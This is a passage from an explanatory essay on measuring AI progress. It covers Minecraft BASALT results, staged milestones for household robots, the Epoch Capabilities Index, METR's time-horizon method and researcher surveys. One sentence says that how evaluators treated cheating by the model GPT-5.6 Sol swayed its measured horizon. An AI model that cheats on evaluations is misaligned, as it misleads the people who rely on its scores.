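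Two players are a weak human baseline, especially since both helped create the dataset that came out of the competition. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes that dataset, which is the source of the average times in the table. The dataset contains nearly 14,000 recordings by experienced players, who succeeded in 92% to 98% of their attempts, depending on the task. Success only meant that the player ended the attempt deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, so the success rates don't show how good the waterfalls were.

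The judges also answered narrower questions. GoUp's agent came fairly close to the humans in how often it made a waterfall, but it was much worse at choosing a good place for one and at taking the picture. Recording only whether there was a waterfall would have missed most of the gap between the agent and the humans.

### Minecraft agents since 2022

Much of the later work on Minecraft has aimed at getting a diamond, which takes a long series of steps but is easy to score. One VPT model got a diamond in 20% of its attempts. Human players given 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe found diamonds in 15% of theirs, though the conditions may have differed. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned from recordings to predict what would happen in the game, then practised inside its own predictions. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it was the first agent to get diamonds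 without playing the real game during training. It got a diamond in 0.7% of its test runs.

*SIMA 2* (2025) presents a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in many 3D games and, by the company's account, substantially closes the gap with human players. *MineExplorer* (2026) tests how AI models explore Minecraft. People watched videos of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to check whether it had really completed each step. In *EviCraft* (2026), 30 human operators each attempted the diamond stage once, with the same supplies and budget as the AI. They could only call the same ready-made abilities that the AI used, so their results are a human baseline for deciding what to do, but not for playing Minecraft with a keyboard.

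In October 2026, Ryu, Chen and colleagues returned to the BASALT tasks with an agent called Mirror, described in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. A video model predicts what the next moments of good play would look like, and a second model works out which keys and mouse movements would produce them. The second model starts with no information about the controls and learns them by trying to follow the predictions. Five hours of play were enough for Mirror to beat the earlier learned agents. In another version, the second model learned from recordings of human players' actions.

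| Task | Mirror, self-taught | Mirror, with human action data | Best other learned agent | GoUp's scripts | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 82% | 91% | 64% | 36% | 95% |
| Make a waterfall | 36% | 45% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Build an animal pen | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| Build a village house | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror's 91% success rate at finding caves looks close to the human rate of 95%. But the AI figures come from only 11 worlds, so Mirror succeeded in ten, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The human rate must come from a different number of attempts, because no score out of 11 rounds to 95%.

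Ryu and colleagues also replaced the judges with fixed criteria. An agent passed the waterfall task if it placed the water and ended the attempt facing the waterfall, regardless of whether the result was beautiful. Fixed criteria can make an agent seem closer to humans than judges' scores do. GoUp's houses passed 91% of the time, close to the human 100%, but the judges in 2022 had scored GoUp's houses at 1.11 and the humans' at 2.28 and 2.34.

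No published test up to late 2026 appears to show an AI system at human level on BASALT. The 2022 judges rated every agent well below both humans on all four tasks, and even under looser criteria in 2026, no learned agent could build a pen or a house. Steiner was right to expect this test to be hard. The poor results may partly reflect a lack of effort, since none of the systems that Ryu and colleagues compared is a frontier general-purpose model like those that mastered the question sets.

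### Testing robots

Real robots cost more to test than game characters. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that someone has to provide the hardware and put everything back in place after each attempt. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark from Stanford, avoids both tasks by simulating household activities, and software can check whether each object ended up in the right state. But simulated results carry over to real robots less reliably for handling objects than for moving around, because the simulator has to get the forces of every touch right.

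RoboArena tests control programs on real robots and scores them in a similar way to BASALT. Volunteers compare pairs of programs, and the results give each program an Elo rating, as in chess. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours this approach because it needs fewer expensive trials. But it is open to abuse. Some volunteer teams often failed to complete their assigned comparisons, which could distort the ratings if they left out the ones that went badly for them.

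The most quoted figure on household robots is that they fail about 88% of household tasks, a finding from Stanford's AI Index reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts the failure rate of AI agents at roughly one attempt in three. The two rates come from different tasks, so they don't measure how much harder the physical world is. The household failure rate also depends on which tasks are included, so a timeline would work better if it tracked each task separately.

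### Epoch AI's deployment stages

Epoch AI published such a breakdown in February 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) places 14 tasks on a five-stage scale according to the best robot of any shape for each task. It counts only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most robots now in factories.

| Stage | Industry | Home | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
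| Early research (only fragments shown) | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | – |
| Significant limits in the lab (separate skills, severe constraints) | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | – |
| Validated in the lab (most of the task, reasonably reliable) | Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt | Folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | – |
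| Pilot deployment (real use, limited area) | – | – | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment (proven commercial use) | Picking and placing varied items | – | Underwater inspection |

Navigation is furthest ahead because it tolerates small errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The only industrial task in production takes place in a warehouse, which people can design around the robot. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area without people, and calls for help when it can't handle something. Interviews with roboticists suggest that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, but interviews are weaker evidence than a published test.

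None of the six household tasks had reached a pilot. Rivière and Denain consider the main bottleneck to be transfer, the ability to handle objects, rooms and tasks that a robot was not trained on. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but speed matters less because a household robot can work while its owner is out.

The scale's top two stages depend on price, regulation and demand as well as ability, which is a drawback for a capabilities timeline. But paying customers are outside judges, and they are harder to impress than viewers of an edited video.

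### What the home demonstrations show

A viewer of a robot video needs to know whether a person was controlling the robot, whether it had trained in that room, and how often it fails. Rivière and Denain's account answers these questions only in part:

| Demonstration | Remote operator | Setting | Success rate given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna: folding napkins | None in a 24-hour run | One type of item | 99.4% of more than 850 |
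| Physical Intelligence: folding laundry | None reported | Included 50 new items in a new home | 95% for T-shirts and shorts; 75% for harder items such as jeans |
| Physical Intelligence: tidying a bedroom | None reported | Homes outside the training data, according to the company | None; first attempts often fail |
| Galaxea: making a bed | None reported | Controlled room | 78% for following instructions |
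| Figure: loading a dishwasher | None reported | No new kitchens | None |
| Sunday: handling cutlery | None reported | Unseen houses, according to the company | None |
| Loki: taking a rubbish bag out of a building | Yes, in many unusual cases | Campuses and offices | None |
| Tesla: putting a rubbish bag in an outdoor bin | None reported | The company's training warehouse | None |
| 1X: watering plants | Apparently yes | Not stated | None |

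Dyna has the strongest result for reliability. Its robots also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the quality check. Physical Intelligence has better evidence of transfer, but its robot is less reliable. No result in the table shows high reliability on varied objects in an unfamiliar place, which a household robot needs.

Success rates for single items also overstate how often a robot would complete a whole task. The laundry milestone described earlier requires a robot to handle 25 items without a mistake. A robot that folds each item correctly 95% of the time, with no second try, would finish only 28% of loads (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28). At the 99.4% that Dyna achieved with napkins, it would finish 86%. To finish 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.6% per item. These figures cover only folding, and the milestone also requires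 washing.

In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an engineer who designed a set of challenge tasks says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He thought a robot would need to sense force to turn a key or spread peanut butter. Physical Intelligence's robots did both by sight, after people had demonstrated the tasks by operating the robots remotely. Remote operation is a normal way to train a robot and is a problem only if it continues during the test. According to the article's headline, the robots beat the test within months, but one good video was enough to pass, and Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's average success rate on these tasks was about 52%.

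### From a known towel to an unfamiliar house

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a well-known physical milestone, the coffee test. To pass, a machine has to go into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug, and work out how to use an appliance it may never have seen.

The task is a good choice because nearly every adult can do it and kitchens differ so much. The wording needs to be stricter, since it would let a robot carry its own coffee maker from house to house. A checkable version would require the robot to use only what is in the kitchen, with homes chosen the same way as in the laundry milestone. In February 2026 robots were some way from this. Apart from using dishwashers, they had done little more with kitchen appliances than close a microwave door.

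The coffee test combines several difficulties, so we learn little from it about progress until a robot passes. A series of milestones can add the difficulties gradually. The series below is a proposal, and its evidence comes from Rivière and Denain's survey.

| Milestone | What makes it harder | Evidence by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fold 200 towels of one kind at a fixed station, with at most two failures | Known object, known room | Claimed: 99.4% on napkins |
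| 2. Fold 200 garments it has never seen, with at most two failures | New objects | Not met: at best 95%, on T-shirts and shorts |
| 3. Tidy a bedroom in at least 18 of 20 unseen homes | New rooms | Transfer claimed, no success rate |
| 4. Make coffee in at least 18 of 20 unseen homes | New appliances, a chain of steps | Not shown |
| 5. Do whichever of ten chores the owner chooses that day, in at least 18 of 20 unseen homes | Choice of task | Not shown |
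| 6. Keep house in 20 unseen homes for four weeks, with at most one call for help per home each week | Surprises and wear | Not shown |

This order is less of a guess than the order of Karnofsky's school exams, because each milestone broadly keeps the earlier difficulties and adds another. We can't infer from it how long each step will take, and the last could take much longer than the rest. A robot that does ten chores a day, with a 99% chance of success at each, has only a 6% chance of getting through four weeks, or 280 chores, without a failure. The milestone therefore allows some calls for help, as people would with a new cleaner.

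### Moravec's paradox

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests or at board games, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move around. He argued that evolution has refined perception and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us although they are extremely complex. In his view, abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard mainly because we are not very good at it.

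The record since then supports part of this, but the paradox has narrowed to skilled handling of varied objects. By September 2026 AI had solved a whole set of research-level mathematics problems, whereas in February 2026 the closest a robot had come to building IKEA furniture was positioning planks of a single type while a person did the screwing. Perception is now a weaker example of the paradox, since software has been telling dogs from cats for years and Physical Intelligence's robots find a keyhole by sight. Moving from place to place is a weaker example still. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist interviewed in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*, points out that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a human, but are not close to people in dexterity.

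Dexterity cannot be the whole problem, though, because learned agents still can't build a house in Minecraft, where they have no fingers to control. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's games in its better harness, so AI isn't bad at acting in general either. But those games are turn-based, so the model has unlimited time to think before each move. A BASALT agent acts 20 times a second, can take up to 14,400 actions on a house, and has to recover from its own mistakes as it goes.

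Another explanation is a shortage of data. The internet is full of text and video, but very little of it records what someone's hands or fingers were doing. Ryu and colleagues partly blame this kind of shortage for their self-taught agent's failure to reach diamonds, as they had only a few hours of human play for each of the later stages. If evolution made these skills inherently complex, progress should stay slow, but if the problem is data, companies can pay people to demonstrate chores, and progress could be quick. The speed at which robots learned the challenge tasks favours the data explanation, though their 52% success rate is a reason not to rely on it too much.

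### Whether the timeline needs robots

People disagree about whether AI could transform the world without meeting any of these physical milestones. Those who think it could do so usually expect the change to come through research, as Karnofsky did. The AI could tell human technicians what to build and test, and might improve robots along the way. Rivière and Denain describe a related view that factories have already divided their work into narrow tasks for machines and thinking tasks for people, so robots with better hands would take over few of the remaining jobs.

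The case for including physical milestones is that the industrial revolution changed how people made and moved things, and an AI that depends on people for experiments, construction and repairs can work only as fast as they do. In manufacturing, more general robots could also bring automation to small firms that can't afford a custom assembly line. Construction might gain most, because its productivity has barely grown in decades, but current robots can't handle the way building sites keep changing. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree widely about when AI could keep itself going without people. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it may never happen.

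There is also some evidence that progress in thinking carries over to robots. Anthropic tested general-purpose models as supervisors of a control program trained to move a robot arm. Earlier models interfered and made the arm perform much worse. The best current models reduce its performance only slightly, and the strongest already help on tasks that the control program can't do alone. If this trend continues, AI could reach seemingly distant physical milestones in quick succession after the intellectual ones.

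The two kinds of milestone therefore belong in separate columns of a timeline. In a single column, a robot's trouble with a coffee maker could make AI look far from automating research, or a mathematical proof could be mistaken for progress on housework. The physical column should also include work outside the home. Household chores are a demanding test of transfer, but a robot that can wire a new building or run an unfamiliar laboratory would matter more to the economy than one that can do chores.

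## Comparing different tests on one scale

Separate columns keep progress in mathematics from being counted as progress in housework, but the tests within a column are also hard to compare. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K's school arithmetic and 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a contest for strong high-school mathematicians, according to Epoch AI's benchmark data. We can't tell from these scores how far GPT-4 was from research mathematics or how much the next model improved. To answer such questions, researchers have worked out the difficulty of tests from the scores of many models, measured tasks by how long they take people, and rated what each question requires.

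### Why percentages mislead

The same score can reflect very different levels of ability on different tests. Blind guessing earns about 25% on a four-option test such as the ARC Challenge Set. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 25% to 27% on FrontierMath, depending on how long it was set to think, and no other model in Epoch AI's data did better. Flawed questions can also keep the highest achievable score well below 100%, as they did on SWE-bench Verified.

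The same gain in score also means different things on different tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally difficult, the score rises quickly when models reach that level and hardly moves before or after. If their difficulty varies widely, the score rises slowly over a long range, but only a few questions measure any one level, so the results are noisy.

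*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that to judge how hard a question is, we need to know how capable the models that fail it are, as well as how many fail. A question that ten weak models fail may be easier than one that five strong models fail. But we also need to know how hard the questions are to judge how capable the models are, so we have to estimate both together.

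### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, compares results from different tests by placing each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on the same scale. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied it to AI, with video games as the questions and AI techniques as the test-takers.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a similar method for whole benchmarks. Their formula for the score of a model on a benchmark is:

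score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a much weaker one scores near 0% and a much stronger one near 100%. The slope says how sharply the score rises in between, so it is steep for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard. The formula is easier to work with in terms of odds, where ln is the natural logarithm:

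ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = slope × (ability − difficulty)

Suppose two models, Ash and Birch, take two tests:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 73% (log odds 1) | 5% (log odds −3) |
| Birch | 95% (log odds 3) | 73% (log odds 1) |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we choose them by giving the easy test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The rest follows from the scores:

1. On the easy test, log odds now equal ability, so Ash's ability is 1 and Birch's is 3.
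2. On the hard test, slope × (1 − difficulty) = −3 for Ash and slope × (3 − difficulty) = 1 for Birch.
3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives slope × 2 = 4, so the slope is 2.
4. Putting that back into either equation gives a difficulty of 2.5.

A third model, Cedar, takes only the hard test and scores 95%. Its log odds are 3, so 2 × (ability − 2.5) = 3 and its ability is 4. We can therefore predict that Cedar would score about 98% on the easy test. The example also shows that equal gaps in percentage scores can reflect different gaps in ability. On the easy test, Birch scored 95% and Ash scored 73%, a difference of 2 units of ability. On the hard test, Cedar scored 95% and Birch scored 73%, a difference of only 1 unit.

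The overlap makes this possible, because if Ash had taken only the easy test and Birch only the hard one, we could not have told whether Birch was a strong model or the hard test was easier than we thought.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. No set of numbers fits that many scores exactly, so they used a computer to find the closest fit. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because that was too little data to compare it reliably with the others.

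Unlike ordinary item response theory, their method uses a benchmark's average score rather than the answers to individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. This lets them include more tests, but splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even though the models and questions would be the same. The estimated difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also probably too high, since most models score near zero on them and the curve is flat there.

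### The index from GPT-4 onward

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to a growing set of results. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no maximum. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change to the calculation that estimates uncertainty better.

| Model | Released | Index |
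|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The last figure comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

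A point on the index has no meaning by itself, but equal gaps are meant to be equally impressive. The 40 points from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra should therefore represent twice as much progress as the 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. When the index began, 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

Small differences in score mean little. For example, the 90% confidence interval for o1 runs from about 141 to 144. Scores can also change after a model's release, because each new result changes the whole calculation. Lee gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by late October 2026 its score had risen to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place.

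A milestone of "170 on the index" would therefore be a poor choice, because a model's score could reach 170 or fall back below it without anyone retesting the model. The index is better for measuring how fast the field is progressing.

### METR's time horizon

The index has no familiar units, whereas METR's scale uses minutes and hours of human work. The idea of rating AI by how long tasks take people is older than METR's measurements. Karnofsky had imagined AI progressing from one-second tasks to ten-second tasks, and in 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a similar definition. His term "t-AGI" means a system that can outdo the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert gets a fixed time, t, per task. A one-month AGI, for example, would beat most experts who had a month.

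Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, and nobody has a list of those. METR made the idea measurable by requiring much less. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) based the time horizon on a fixed set of tasks, mostly in software. They timed people with relevant expertise, but a model only has to produce a result that passes, not beat those people.

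The measurement has four steps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe them for METR's current set of 228 tasks:

1. Software engineers try each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. For times of 30, 60 and 120 minutes, it is 60 minutes.
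2. The AI system tries each task several times by itself, with the same instructions and the same automatic scoring. The time it takes doesn't count.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The measured times may also be too low for some tasks, because they come only from successful attempts and leave out everyone who worked for hours and failed.

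The curve in step 3 is the S-shape from item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty:

ln(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = a − b × log₂(minutes)

Because the logarithm is base 2, each doubling of a task's length lowers the model's log odds of success by b. The number a reflects the model's ability.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, makes a convenient example. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for it on an earlier set of tasks as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. We can recover the whole curve from these two numbers:

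1. The log odds are 0 at a 50% chance of success and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%.
2. Going from 20 minutes to 55 takes 1.46 doublings, so b = 1.39 ÷ 1.46 = 0.95.
3. At 55 minutes, a − 0.95 × log₂(55) = 0, so a = 5.49.
4. For a four-hour task, the log odds are 5.49 − 0.95 × log₂(240) = −2.02, which is a 12% chance of success.

The 80% horizon is little more than a third of the 50% horizon, which matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers a simple explanation for the gap. If a model has the same risk of making a fatal mistake in each minute the task would take a human, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon is about 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be 18 minutes, close to METR's figure of 20.

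Neither curve is a reliable guide to very high success rates, so a milestone that requires near-perfect work needs its own test. For a 99% success rate, METR's curve gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two minutes, while Ord's gives 48 seconds.

A 50% time horizon of one hour means something closer to "the model can do half of the one-hour tasks" than to "the model has an even chance at any one-hour task". Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the model either succeeded every time or failed every time. Only about 60% of pairs would look like that if each attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve. Retrying a failed task will therefore often not help.

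### The series and its upper limit

The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the last comes from METR's chart in May 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
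| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculation, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. With the full reduction, GPT-5's horizon would be 171 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's would be 256 minutes. This change is large for a pass mark but small for the trend, since 20% is about a third of one doubling and the horizon doubled more than six times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

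METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% requires many tasks shorter than that length and many longer. GPT-4 failed most of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed many of them, so their 50% points were well inside the range of task lengths. A model that completes most of the longest tasks has a 50% point near the top of that range or above it.

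Only five tasks are that long, so each pass or failure changes a model's success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. How evaluators treat cheating can then affect the result more than the model's ability does, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Adding longer tasks to the test would help, but it would not settle what the longer horizons mean. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then compared that with the time it takes a person. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes the difference is small, so a 25-minute task is barely harder than a 3-minute one. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold increase. The relationship could flatten or steepen again beyond the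 longest current tasks, and nobody can know until someone builds and times longer ones.

The flat stretch matters most for GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A curve that allows for it fits their results better and changes their horizons substantially, but for the strongest models it is nearly the same as the kind METR uses. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, their results almost matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). Even with the flat stretch, the chart seems to be a good record of ability at software tasks, but readers should not take its labels in minutes too literally.

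### Rating what each question demands

Both scales need results before they can place a test. Several models have to take a benchmark before Epoch AI can estimate its difficulty, and METR has to time people as they spend hours on a task. A third method rates the questions themselves, so it can place a milestone that no system has tried.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) presents 18 rubrics for this. Some cover abilities, such as attention, comprehension, logical and quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, and knowing what one doesn't know. Others cover knowledge, with separate scales for natural science, mathematics, social science and everyday life. A third group covers features that make a question harder without requiring a new ability, such as its length and how unusual it is.

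Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5 and beyond. The top label, 5+, covers anything more demanding than the rubric's hardest example. The OECD's levels also describe human abilities in words, but they apply to AI as a whole, while these rubrics apply to individual questions.

A language model applies the rubrics because people would take far too long. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first collection, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Each question has 18 ratings, for 289,944 ratings in total.

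The ratings show what a benchmark tests. They can reveal, for example, that a supposed test of reasoning mostly requires knowledge. Plotting a model's success rate against the demand level on each scale gives a profile of its abilities. A program called an assessor can also learn from a model's past successes and failures at different demand levels, then estimate the model's chance of getting a new question right.

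Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models this way. They report that the assessor predicted individual results better than programs trained on the wording of the questions without the ratings. The advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks new to the assessor, the case that matters for a list of future milestones.

Unlike a score on Epoch AI's index, a level stays the same when new models arrive, but its accuracy depends on the rubric and the model that applies it. If the rubrics leave out something that makes a task hard, the assessor can be confidently wrong.

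### Three tests on three scales

School arithmetic, research mathematics and laundry are good cases for trying to compare different tests on one scale, because a timeline that runs to transformative AI may have to cover all three. The index column below relies on Epoch AI's data. The other two columns are rough estimates, because nobody has published these ratings or times for all three tasks.

| Test | Epoch Capabilities Index | Time for a person | Demand levels |
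|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | Models at about 110 get half right | A minute or two per problem | Low, apart from some quantitative reasoning |
| FrontierMath, without Tier 4 (advanced to research mathematics) | A model at 150 gets about a quarter right | Hours to days per problem | At or near the top for mathematical knowledge and reasoning |
| Folding a load of laundry in an unfamiliar home | No place on the scale | Under half an hour | Low on all 18 scales |

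The index works well for the two mathematics tests. It also places the mock AIME between them, at about 138, the score at which models get half of it right. But Ho and colleagues' 38 benchmarks include no household task, and adding one would not be enough to connect laundry folding to mathematics, because there is no overlap between the programs that control laundry robots and the models that take mathematics tests. Tests like Anthropic's, in which general-purpose models supervise a robot arm, could provide that overlap if enough models took them.

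The time horizon can place all three tests, but it badly underestimates how hard laundry is for AI. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, so a half-hour chore should be easy, yet as of February 2026 no robot had gone beyond laboratory demonstrations of basic folding. The scale assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Ord notes that this fails for simple spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, which are quick for people but hard for AI, and for other tasks that are slow for people but easy for AI.

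Even among computer tasks, the time a task takes humans doesn't always predict how well AI will do. Nguyen and Fithian cite one of METR's own studies, in which human time was a poor guide to AI's success at understanding videos, and a 2026 study of a broad range of paid work with a similar result. They see robotics as a promising field for a scale of this kind, but warn that human time may not be the right measure there.

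Demand levels don't work for the laundry either, but for a different reason. The ADeLe questions are all text, and none of the 18 rubrics covers grip, touch or reacting in time. The question "How do you fold a shirt?" demands a little everyday knowledge and some spatial reasoning. An assessor would rightly predict that a language model can answer it, but that is no evidence of whether a robot can fold a shirt. Someone could write rubrics for physical demands, such as how much a material deforms or how precise a grasp has to be. That seems the most promising way to put household tasks on a common scale, because it needs neither overlapping results nor data on how long people take.

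Research mathematics causes a milder problem. A FrontierMath problem and a question that mathematicians have failed to answer for decades could both get 5+ for reasoning, so the rubrics can't distinguish between the milestones near the end of a timeline, where the differences matter most.

### Whether one number hides too much

Critics of a single scale object that averaging hides how uneven AI's abilities are. Epoch AI's own figures show some of this. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, but Lee reports that it would have scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 was two points behind it overall but three points ahead on software, at 167, so anyone using the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the one that scored lower on software.

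The difference between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. That is enough to matter to a customer but small in a timeline covering decades.

The main argument for giving each model a single ability number is that it predicts much of the model's performance across tests. Ho and colleagues compared actual benchmark scores with the scores their formula gives using only that number for each model. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. This overstates its predictive power, because they had estimated the abilities from the same scores. METR's time horizon is a better check because it was not among their benchmarks. The single number accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical individual benchmark accounted for 62%.

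The formula's errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Burnham found that two numbers explain most of the differences between models. One is roughly the general ability that the index measures. He called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

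So I think the defence succeeds for comparing language models with each other. It is much weaker as an argument that a high score implies any particular ability, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Almost any two benchmarks will therefore correlate across several years of releases, whether or not they depend on a shared ability.

Scores on different tests may correlate because they reflect one general ability, which Epoch AI suggests might depend on how much material a system can handle while still reasoning coherently. We would then expect this ability to help with new kinds of task as well. If companies have instead bought training data for one subject after another, the correlation will fail in the subjects they neglect. Household robotics, where data is scarce, could be one of these.

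A test on which every model scores zero also has almost no effect on the index, however important the missing ability is, because it can't raise or lower one model relative to another. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the index, though both scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

Benchmarks rarely measure some other qualities. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026) solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. An employer would notice such a fault within days, but it might not lower the model's score on a mathematics benchmark at all.

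A timeline can use the index to show how fast AI is advancing and the time horizon to describe its progress on software. It should not use either to determine whether AI has met a milestone in memory, judgement or housework. Those milestones need their own tests, even if AI systems score zero at first.

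## Putting dates on milestones, and how past dates fared

Once a milestone has its own test, people can predict when AI will pass it by asking experts, or by measuring how fast AI has been improving and assuming that rate will continue. Both methods have produced dates that have since passed or that AI has beaten, so we can check how well they worked.

### Asking researchers about concrete tasks

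Five years before Steiner's comment, Katja Grace (2016) made a very similar request in *Concrete AI tasks bleg*. She asked for tasks that AI couldn't do yet but might do before it surpassed humans at everything. Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, planned to have AI researchers predict when AI would manage each task.

She wanted the tasks to cover all the branches of AI and to range from nearly possible to very hard. She also wanted each task to resemble an existing research project, involve a specific technical problem and correspond to a large change in the world. Few tasks do all three. Assembling any LEGO set from the instructions, one of her 13 examples, is easy to picture as a research project but would change little. Replacing all drivers would change a great deal but take far more than one project.

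Her other examples included winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, routinely proving theorems that journals would publish, and beating the best human runner over five kilometres of rough terrain. She gave no rules for judging them.

### How a survey turns answers into a date

AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. Each time, it asked about particular tasks and about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The number of respondents below comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

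| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machines beating people at every task | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years |

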